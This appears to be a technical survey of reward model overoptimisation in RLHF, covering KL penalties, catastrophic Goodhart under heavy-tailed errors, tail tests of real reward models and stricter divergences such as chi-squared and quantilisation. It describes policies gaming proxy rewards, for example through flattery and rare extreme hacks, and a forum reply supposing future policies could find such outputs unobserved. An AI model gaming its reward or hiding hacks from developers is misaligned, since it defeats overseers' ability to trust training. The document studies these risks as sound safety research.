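The researchers were less confident in this result than in their others because it could depend on training settings. In the discussion under leogao's forum post *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which introduced the paper, they say they saw the same behaviour in other environments, but not always with other settings. One guess in that discussion is that proxy scores are higher because a penalised run takes many more steps to reach a given KL and does something odd in the extra steps.

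In a more recent experiment, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. When they raised the penalty strength from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell and the policy's answers beat the starting model's more often. This probably doesn't contradict the earlier evidence, though it appears to, because they compared runs after equal amounts of training, when the weakly penalised policy had presumably moved much further from the starting model. Stopping that policy's training earlier might have helped it just as much. Developers should compare runs at equal KL before concluding that a penalty did more than slow training down.

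### Where the square root comes from

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends Gao's reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward, the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit in KL. The true reward can therefore rise and then fall as KL grows, even without an explicit reward model.

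Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof of why gains should grow with the square root of KL. Suppose some quantity X, such as the true reward, has a Gaussian distribution under the base policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A standard inequality, which is also behind the correction term in the last section, holds for every positive t:

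$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{t}+\frac{1}{t}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{tX}\big]$$

For a Gaussian, the last term equals $t\sigma^2/2$. A small t makes the first term large and a large t makes the second term large. The best choice is $t=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

An exponential tilt reaches this bound exactly, and best-of-n comes close. The best of 1,000 Gaussian draws averages 3.24σ above the mean, while the bound for the same KL is 3.44σ.

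Aouad and colleagues then asked how the amount of preference data changes the limit. In their model, the gain from M comparisons is at most roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\log(pM)\}}$, where p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Increasing KL beyond about log(pM) brings no further gain, because there isn't enough data to identify better answers. A thousand times more data raises that threshold by only 6.9 nats.

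They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew in proportion to the square root of log M, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M curve fitted about equally well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns to data is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. All the results come from best-of-n and from reweighting base-policy samples, not from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

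The theory explains the rise and the levelling off in Gao's curves but not the fall. It assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy never lowers the true reward on average. Gao and colleagues similarly note that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, the expected true reward always rises with the proxy score, though by a smaller amount. They attribute the fall to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

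### When errors are heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues consider errors that aren't Gaussian. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error X, and their results depend on whether X is heavy-tailed under the base policy. Neither the inequality above nor the guarantee in the last section gives a limit for a heavy-tailed error, and their first theorem shows that no such limit exists. For any heavy-tailed distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

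The proof is a recipe. Pick a high threshold, and raise the probability of values beyond it to some constant divided by the threshold. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for x above 1. The base policy then produces errors above 10,000 once in a hundred million outputs. Raising that probability to 0.001 costs

$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}}+0.999\,\log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}}\approx 0.0105\ \text{nats}$$

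Each of these outputs has an error of at least 10,000, so they alone add at least 10 to the average. Errors beyond the threshold average 20,000 in this distribution, so the mean rises by about 20. If the error were Gaussian, the same 0.0105 nats could raise its mean by at most 0.145σ.

A higher threshold makes the contrast greater:

| Threshold | Probability under the base policy | New probability | KL in nats | Rise in mean error | Largest possible rise for a Gaussian |
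|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 thousand | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 20 | 1.09σ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0105 | 20 | 0.145σ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 20 | 0.017σ |

The threshold can rise indefinitely, so the KL can approach zero while the proxy reward stays 20 points higher. A bigger constant in the recipe gives a bigger gain. The penalty fails because it depends on the logarithm of the density ratio. Making an output 100,000 times likelier gives a log ratio of 11.5 nats, but the policy produces that output only one time in a thousand, so it adds only about 0.012 nats to the KL.

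By the second theorem, a limit on KL also limits the mean of any light-tailed quantity, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. Suppose the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed. Then some policies very close to the base policy have enormous proxy rewards, but none has a true reward much above the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

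These two theorems are about distributions of numbers, and the third extends them to language models, which choose tokens. Adding a given token to a text always gives the same result, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts can therefore be produced by a policy that picks each token with the probability that distribution gives it, conditional on the text so far. KL adds up over tokens, so a tiny total means a tiny divergence at every step. The argument needs a policy class rich enough to contain this policy, and it doesn't cover tasks where the environment responds unpredictably.

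### The good case and its assumption

The fourth theorem gives conditions under which weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without bound: the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward under the base policy, and the averages involved are finite, the optimal policy has exactly the true reward it would have had with a perfect proxy and the same beta. This is because the tilt multiplies base probabilities by exp((true reward + error)/beta), which is the product of one factor for the true reward and another for the error. Under independence, the tilt acts on each separately.

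The error still uses up part of the KL budget. If the true reward and the error are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a budget of 2 nats raises the true reward by 0.89, compared with 2 for a perfect proxy. More than half of the possible gain is lost, but the true reward never falls.

Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors probably aren't independent of the true reward, but they show with an example that the independence assumption is hard to weaken. Suppose the true reward V is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals V plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between -1 and 1, and equals V otherwise. The proxy is then unbiased at every value of V, and all its errors are light-tailed. Yet outputs with very high proxy scores nearly always have a V between -1 and 1 and a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting true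 reward at 0, but it is 1, because within the noisy range a higher V makes a high score more likely. They are still right that optimising past a certain level brings no more true reward.

Kwa and colleagues measured light tails in the reward models they tested, but light-tailed, independent errors can't produce the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, so features that wrongly raise the reward model's score also make answers worse. They can't rule out that better searches would reveal heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones didn't.

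If dependence is the explanation, heavy tails are not the only concern for developers. In the summarising example, the true reward still collapsed under a weak penalty, even though there were no extreme values.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A model with a limited context window can score only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues still treat scores as heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range.

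They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Pythia's scores looked roughly Gaussian, while Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They then had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which are closer to what a real base policy produces. Starling's scores on these texts looked roughly Gaussian.

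Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring texts with a method designed for attacking safety training. The best text they found scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about -1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would raise the average reward by about 0.026, with a KL of 13.35 nats from Llama. Picking the best of about 1.7 million Llama samples would give the same KL. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a tiny KL is enough to reach a huge score.

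They conclude that the models they tested appear light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, and they tested only two models, both now old.

More recent work mostly shows that such measurements need care. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a full tail model nor checked whether their estimates were stable. Zhou studied scorers that rate how toxic a text is, rather than reward models, and found two ways to get a false result. The first is to use too few prompts. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to change the tail index (positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential ones) by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the change was 0.009. The second is to use scores limited to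 between 0 and 1. With these toxicity scores, the tails looked very heavy, with indices from 0.9 to 1.2, but this was due to the scale of the scores, because the indices were between -0.18 and 0 after a transformation removed the limits.

Zhou's results don't overturn the finding about Starling, but they mean a few plots are weak evidence in either direction. Sampling also misses the very rare outputs on which the first theorem depends, as described in the last section.

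*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt, but from rewards between 0 and 1, so the index describes how quickly scores become rarer near the maximum. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately make rewards heavy-tailed and attack reward models with chosen tokens, to test penalties that are harsher than KL on large density ratios. Neither paper establishes how often current reward models make huge errors in normal use. Kwa and colleagues expect the risk to grow if future rewards come from real-world outcomes such as profits, since many such quantities are heavy-tailed.

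### Would training find the bad policies?

The theorems prove that bad policies exist, but not that training produces them. When the error is heavy-tailed, the penalised objective has no maximum, because some policies score arbitrarily high at any beta. Policies that barely differ from the base policy are only one family of these high scorers. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL would both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too.

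They are more pessimistic about a hard cap on KL. A policy at the cap can still raise its proxy score by making its rare hacks more extreme, but to stay within the cap it must either hack less often or let the quality of its ordinary answers fall. Once the hacks supply most of the score, letting quality fall lowers the score less than hacking less often would. They offer this as an informal argument from a toy model.

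A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the paper, objected that developers would notice. Training could only learn such a policy by coming across some of the extreme outputs, and their enormous rewards would stand out. The example above supports this objection for current methods. A run of two million samples from the base policy would have about a 2% chance of including even one error above 10,000, and a developer who logged the highest rewards would almost certainly notice it. The reply in that discussion was that future training methods might optimise better and be harder to inspect, so that a policy could find such outputs without producing them under observation.

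### Bounding the reward

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward removes catastrophic Goodhart. If the proxy always lies between 0 and B, its mean can rise by at most $B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A KL divergence of 0.0105 nats, which allowed a 20-point rise in the heavy-tailed example, would then allow a rise of at most 0.07B. Limiting the density ratio itself would also prevent catastrophic Goodhart, even with unbounded rewards.

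Bounding the reward doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking, as Fu and colleagues' experiments show. They trained the Gemma model with several modified rewards and had another language model compare its answers with the starting model's. The model trained on the raw reward won 0.1% of comparisons after adjusting for length. It won 70.8% when they passed the reward through an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and is centred on the score of a reference answer, and 67.0% when they rescaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1. Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its mean also bounded it, but the model then won 0%. The shape of the function therefore mattered, and Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to more stable training.

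Bounding the proxy can also make it worse. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. If the developers clip the agent's profits and losses, it has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a merely large one.

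## Choosing the divergence

A designer who can't bound the reward can instead choose a divergence that penalises large density ratios more heavily than KL does. Divergences differ most in how they treat outputs the base policy almost never produces.

### A one-in-a-million test

Suppose the base policy gives a disastrous kind of answer one time in a million. How likely can a trained policy make that kind of answer while staying within a limit on its divergence from the base policy?

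Call the base probability $p$ and the new probability $x$. The cheapest way to reach $x$ is to multiply the probability of every disastrous answer by $x/p$ and the probability of every other answer by $(1-x)/(1-p)$, because uneven changes only add to the divergence. The limits then become conditions on two numbers. For a KL limit $K$, a chi-squared limit $C$ and a cap $M$ on the density ratio, they are

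$$x\log\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-p}\le K,\qquad \frac{(x-p)^2}{p(1-p)}\le C,\qquad x\le Mp$$

When $p$ is tiny, raising an answer's probability from $p$ to $x$ produces a KL divergence of roughly $x\log(1/p)$. For a one-in-a-million answer, this is about $13.8x$ nats, so a divergence of one nat is enough to raise its probability to nearly a tenth. The chi-squared divergence is roughly $x^2/p$, which is far higher.

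A fair comparison needs a common scale. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ provides one:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y\pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

As the order approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and as the order goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For any policy, the divergence never falls as the order rises, so the same limit in nats is stricter at higher orders.

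| Limit | Greatest probability at 1 nat | Greatest probability at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL (order 1) | 0.095 | 0.76 |
| Order 2 | 0.0013 | 0.15 |
| Largest density ratio (infinite order) | 0.0000027 | 0.022 |

A Rényi divergence of 1 nat corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of 1.72 at order 2, and to a density ratio of at most $e$, about 2.72, at infinite order. A KL limit of 10 nats allows the policy to give the disastrous answer three times out of four. Training may never find such a policy, but a designer who wants to cap bad outcomes has to consider what the limit permits.

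### Total variation

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outputs. A limit of 0.1 keeps those probabilities within ten percentage points of each other, but it still allows the learned policy to give an answer with probability 0.1 when the base policy gives it one time in a million, or never.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy maximises the proxy reward under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the base policy are those optimal for the proxy. This holds even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

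Suppose that the best policy within the limit raised the probability of some action although a better action was available. Now consider moving a little of that added probability to the better action. Taking it from the first action lowers the total variation by the amount moved, and adding it to the better action raises the total variation by no more than that. The new policy is still within the limit and has a higher proxy reward, so the old policy wasn't the best.

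In the summarising example, the base policy gives a faithful summary with probability 0.70, a copied sentence with probability 0.29 and flattery with probability 0.01. A total variation limit of 0.1 changes these to 0.60, 0.29 and 0.11. The copied sentence has a higher proxy reward than the faithful summary, but its probability stays the same because the policy shifts all the probability it can to flattery. A KL penalty with beta = 2 raised the probabilities of both the copied sentence and flattery. Total variation is a reasonable choice only if the worst outcome is tolerable. If no outcome can have a loss greater than 1, a limit of 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the expected loss.

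### The direction of KL and other f-divergences

KL depends on the order of the two policies. The version used so far, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which machine-learning researchers call reverse KL, averages over the trained policy's outputs. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the base policy's outputs, so it mainly penalises a policy for giving low probability to outputs that the base policy often produces. Under a forward limit of 1 nat, an answer that the base policy gives half the time must keep a probability of at least about 3.5%. Under a reverse limit of 1 nat, its probability can fall to zero, because removing the answer and rescaling the other probabilities gives a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats.

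Forward KL therefore preserves variety well, but it does badly on the one-in-a-million test. Under a limit of 1 nat, the probability of the disastrous answer can reach 0.63, because the penalty gives almost no weight to outputs that the base policy almost never produces. In the summarising example at beta = 2, the optimal policy produces flattery 46% of the time under a forward KL penalty, compared with 6% under reverse KL.

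Both directions belong to a family called f-divergences. Choose a convex function $f$ and average it over the density ratios:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)$$

Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero, as for KL, gives a condition on every output that keeps some probability:

$$r(y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)+\text{constant}$$

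The slope $f'$ is the rate at which the penalty grows as an output becomes likelier. For an output to become 10, 1,000 or a million times likelier, its proxy reward must exceed that of an output whose probability stays the same. The table shows by how much, in units of beta. Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the rows, averages the KL divergences of the two policies from the midpoint between them.

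| Penalty | 10 times likelier | 1,000 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Forward KL | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reverse KL | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Half the chi-squared divergence | 9 | 999 | 999,999 |

Beta has a different meaning for each penalty, so how the marginal penalty grows along each row matters more than the differences between rows. Under Jensen–Shannon and forward KL, the marginal penalty levels off, and an output with a sufficiently high score can become arbitrarily more likely than under the base policy. Under reverse KL, the marginal penalty rises with the logarithm of the density ratio, and under chi-squared it rises in proportion to the ratio.

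### Quantilisation

A cap on the density ratio, the strictest limit in the one-in-a-million test, has a simple optimal policy. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this policy as a replacement for agents that maximise a goal without limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

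A *quantiliser* ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction $q$ of them, in the same proportions as the base policy. To approximate it with $q=0.01$, a developer can draw 1,000 outputs from the base policy, keep the ten with the highest proxy reward and pick one at random.

The density ratio is $1/q$ for the outputs that the quantiliser keeps and zero for the rest. So for any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative,

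$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\sum_y\pi(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\sum_y\frac{\pi_0(y)}{q}\,c(y)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

The expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. The designer doesn't have to know what the cost is or how it relates to the proxy. The cost can be heavy-tailed, as long as its average under the base policy is finite.

The medical assistant described earlier has a base policy that gives useful answers 50% of the time, vague answers 49% and harmful answers 1%. If the proxy mistakenly scores harmful answers highest, a quantiliser with $q=0.5$ keeps all the harmful answers and most of the useful ones. Harmful answers then make up 2% of its output, which is twice the base rate and the most that $q=0.5$ allows. If a harmful answer has a true reward of −10, the average true reward still rises from 0.40 to 0.78. With $q=0.01$, every answer is harmful.

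The method depends heavily on the base policy. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with $q=0.001$ can cause one as often as once in a thousand. The bound applies to whatever the quantiliser samples, whether that is a single action or a whole plan. An agent that quantilises each of ten successive steps with $q=0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times more likely, because the density ratios multiply. To keep the factor at 10, the agent has to quantilise whole plans.

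No policy with the same cap on its density ratio to the base policy has a higher average proxy reward than the quantiliser, because the quantiliser makes the best outputs as likely as the cap allows before giving any probability to worse ones. A looser cap would weaken the guarantee, because if all the cost falls on the output with the largest density ratio, the expected cost is exactly that ratio times the base policy's.

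Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound. Its density ratio, $nu^{n-1}$, never exceeds $n$, so it multiplies any expected cost by at most $n$. Best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base policy, but it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome only to about 0.06, whereas a KL limit of 10 nats would allow 0.76. With the density ratio capped at 10, a quantiliser's outputs rank on average at the 95th percentile of the base policy's, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

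The drawback is lost reward. If proxy rewards under the base policy are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a quantiliser gains 2.67σ at $q=0.01$, 3.37σ at $q=0.001$ and 4.95σ at $q=10^{-6}$. Lowering $q$ from 0.001 to $10^{-6}$ adds 1.6σ of proxy reward and multiplies the possible harm by a thousand.

### Why finite variance is enough for chi-squared

A chi-squared limit falls between KL and the density-ratio cap. Let $w(y)$ be the density ratio and $d(y)$ the amount by which the proxy overrates output $y$, with standard deviation $\sigma_d$ under the base policy. The average of $w$ under the base policy is 1, so the rise in the average error is

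$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[d]=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,\big(w(y)-1\big)\big(d(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[d]\big)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the standard deviations of $w$ and $d$. The variance of $w$ is the chi-squared divergence, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[d]\le\sigma_d\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

A chi-squared divergence of 1.72 can therefore raise the average error by at most 1.31 standard deviations, whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x$ above 1. This error is heavy-tailed, so a KL limit does not bound how far its average can rise. Its standard deviation is 0.87, so the chi-squared limit keeps the rise below 1.14.

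In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, where an error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, the three policies had KL divergences from 0.60 down to 0.00015 nats. Their chi-squared divergences are all about 100, so a moderate chi-squared limit rules out all three. A more elaborate policy could still raise the average error without limit under this constraint, because the errors have infinite variance. In general, a KL limit protects against errors whose exponential has a finite average, a chi-squared limit against errors with finite variance, and a density-ratio cap against any error with a finite average size.

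The inequality also gives a test for guaranteed improvement. The rise in true reward equals the rise in proxy reward minus the rise in error, so if the proxy reward has risen by more than $\sigma_d\sqrt{\chi^2}$, the true reward must have risen too. With an error of standard deviation 0.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.3. The same inequality limits the proxy gain to the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the test can succeed only if the error has a smaller standard deviation than the proxy. As before, a few rare errors can distort any estimate of $\sigma_d$ from samples.

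### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned this idea into a training method for language models. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the tilt formula in reverse. If a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, the reward for an output must be beta times the logarithm of the density ratio, plus a constant. DPO treats that quantity as the policy's implied reward and adjusts the policy until the implied rewards predict which of two answers people preferred.

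Huang and colleagues changed one function in DPO. Where DPO uses $\log z$ for a density ratio $z$, they use

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and for each pair of a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, training maximises

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)}\right)-\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. The method also clips the difference inside the brackets to keep it from becoming extreme.

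The new function is the slope $f'$ for a penalty made of half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. The chi-squared part provides the protection. Huang and colleagues added KL because a pure chi-squared penalty can push an output's probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the implied reward fails. A much smaller KL term would give the same guarantee.

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy's density ratio is at most $1+R/\beta$ under the mixed penalty but can approach $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL alone. When $R=10\beta$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. The first bound follows from comparing the output with the largest ratio, $z$, to one whose ratio is 1 or less. Their rewards differ by at most $R$, so $z+\log z\le 1+R/\beta$, and $\log z\ge 0$ because the largest ratio is at least 1.

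With the mixed penalty at beta = 0.5, the summarising model gives a faithful summary 45% of the time, a copied sentence 49% and flattery 6%, and the true reward is 1.42. With KL alone at the same beta, it gives flattery 91% of the time and the true reward is 0.15. A fairer comparison is KL at beta = 2, which also gives flattery about 6% of the time. Its true reward is 1.32, lower than with the mixed penalty, because a KL penalty strong enough to limit flattery also limits harmless changes among common outputs.

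### The guarantee and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues' guarantee depends on *coverage*, which is how well the comparisons represent the outputs a policy would produce. People compare answers drawn from the base policy, so the implied reward is accurate on average for those answers but may be badly wrong for others. The measure of coverage is the trained policy's average density ratio, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, an error measured under the base policy can grow by at most a factor of the square root of this ratio when measured under the trained policy.

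With $n$ comparisons, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{(1+\chi^2)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The chi-squared divergence here is the comparison policy's, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $V$ bounds the differences between implied rewards. A policy that always gives the same answer has a coverage number of 2 if the base policy gives that answer half the time. If the base probability is one in a million, the coverage number is a million, and matching the policy takes 500,000 times as many comparisons as in the first case. The base policy itself has a coverage number of 1, so with enough data the trained policy can't be much worse than the base policy. DPO's data requirement depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, even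 when the comparison policy is well covered.

The result assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. It also assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty, and that the implied rewards are bounded. The stated rate also requires tuning beta to the comparison policy's coverage, which is unknown in practice. A beta chosen without that knowledge gives a weaker bound, in which the coverage number is no longer under the square root.

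The constants are also very large. The required number of comparisons grows with $e^{4R}$, which is about 485 million when rewards range from 0 to 5. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier analyses of this preference model contain the same kind of factor. The theorem is good evidence that chi-squared uses limited data better than KL, but a developer can't use it to decide how many comparisons to collect.

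They illustrate the difference with four possible answers. One is safe, with value 0.5 and base probability $1/2$. Two are rare, with base probability $1/(2n)$ each, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. The last is worth 0 and has the remaining probability. There is a fair chance that none of the $n$ comparisons includes either rare answer, and the learner may then guess wrongly which of them is good.

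Suppose that happens with $n=100$ and beta = 0.1. The KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time and the safe answer less often than the base policy does, for a true reward of 0.20. With the mixed penalty, the policy gives the safe answer 93% of the time, and its true reward is 0.47. Tuning beta raises the KL-penalised policy's reward considerably, but never above 0.42. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's disadvantage persists at every beta in a more elaborate version of the example, though both versions are constructed to expose the weakness.

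### Support constraints

A *support constraint* depends only on whether the data contain outputs of the same kind, whereas the penalties so far depend on how much more likely an output has become. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) base the constraint on the reward model's training data, arguing that the reward model's scores are reliable only for the kinds of text in that data.

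Dai and colleagues' reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in its own training data. During reinforcement learning, a token counts as supported if its predicted probability is above 0.0001. When the policy picks an unsupported token, the algorithm replaces the estimated future reward with a very low value, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens but can still choose freely among the supported ones. For an idealised version of the algorithm, Dai and colleagues prove that the policy's expected score from the reward model improves at every step until it is the highest possible using only supported tokens. The theorem doesn't cover the reward model's errors on familiar text.

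To check that support matters, they collected answers from an ordinary PPO run and compared the proxy's judgments with those of a larger gold model. The proxy's judgments matched the gold model's on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. The gap was smaller in two repeat runs, at about 9 and 16 percentage points. The share of unsupported answers grew during training.

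The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model trained against proxies of three sizes. The gold score kept rising under the support constraint but eventually fell under most of the alternatives. Policies trained with a KL penalty began to get worse at KL divergences where the constrained policy still showed no decline.

They then trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o as the judge in place of a gold model. After 158 steps, the constrained policy beat the starting model in 61.5% of comparisons. Plain PPO won 46.8%, down from 50.8% at 79 steps, and a method that takes the lowest score from several reward models won 51.8%. This test didn't include a KL penalty, so it shows that the constraint is better than no penalty, but not how it compares with a well-tuned KL penalty.

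The method does need a sensible threshold. Values from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well, but training improved more slowly at 0.001 and at 0.0000001.

A constraint on single tokens also fails the one-in-a-million test. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.001, both are supported, so the policy may produce their one-in-a-million sequence every time. The constraint keeps the policy on text that resembles the reward model's data token by token, which helps when the reward model's errors come from unfamiliar text. If the reward model scores something common in its data too highly, such as flattery, the constraint does not stop the policy from producing it.

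### What stricter limits cost

How much improvement a strict divergence gives up depends on where the improvement would come from. Suppose first that the proxy reward is Gaussian under the base policy, and compare three limits that are all 4.6 nats on the Rényi scale:

| Limit | Best possible gain in proxy reward | Greatest probability of a one-in-a-million outcome |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 4.6 nats | 3.03σ | 0.38 |
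| Chi-squared of 99 | 2.75σ | 0.010 |
| Density ratio of 100 | 2.67σ | 0.0001 |

The density-ratio cap loses 12% of the possible gain but makes the worst case almost 4,000 times less likely. If a policy can improve by favouring good answers that the base policy already gives fairly often, a strict limit loses little of the possible gain.

Limiting the divergence has a drawback when the best answers are rare. A divergence depends only on probabilities, so it treats a brilliant answer and a disastrous one alike if the base policy gives them equally often. If the base policy finds a correct proof one time in a million, the last column of the table also gives the highest probability of producing that proof under each limit. With the density-ratio cap, the policy would still fail 9,999 times out of 10,000.

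The same trade-off appears in penalties. The optimal policy's proxy reward can be lower than another policy's by at most the penalty on that other policy. If the other policy always gives an answer with base probability 0.01, this maximum shortfall is 4.6 beta under KL and 54 beta under Huang and colleagues' mixed penalty. The difference between the two penalties grows as the answer becomes rarer. A designer can lower beta to compensate, but this also loosens the limit on harmful answers.

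A limit on the chi-squared divergence of whole answers becomes stricter as answers get longer, because one plus the divergence multiplies from token to token. A policy with a divergence of only 0.05 at every token reaches about 17,000 over a 200-token answer, so a limit of 1.72 leaves very little room for change at each token.

Even KL has a drawback of this kind. Cohen and colleagues, who aim to prevent catastrophes, accept that a KL limit strict enough to rule out radically inhuman behaviour could also restrict what a superhuman system achieves. They describe their proposal as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and say they have no plan for reaching the highest performance.

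## Measuring distance in actions or in outcomes

A designer who has chosen a divergence must also decide what it compares. KL penalties usually compare the probabilities of actions, but they could instead compare occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each state. The two choices can give very different results, because similar actions can lead to very different outcomes and different actions can lead to the same one.

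Suppose an agent tidying a company's files first keeps or deletes the backup, then keeps or deletes the originals. The base policy deletes 1% of the time at each step, independently, so it loses everything once in 10,000 runs. A trained policy that deletes 5% of the time at each step loses everything once in 400 runs, or 25 times as often. Yet its KL divergence from the base policy, added over both steps, is only 0.083 nats.

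Now suppose the agent can make either choice by typing a command or by clicking in a menu. The base policy types 99% of the time. Another trained policy clicks 99% of the time but keeps and deletes files exactly as often as the base policy does. Its KL divergence from the base policy over actions is 9.0 nats, more than 100 times as large as for the extra deletions. An action limit loose enough to allow this harmless change would also allow a policy to destroy both copies 98% of the time. A limit on divergence over the final state of the files could be far stricter and still allow the change, because that divergence is zero.

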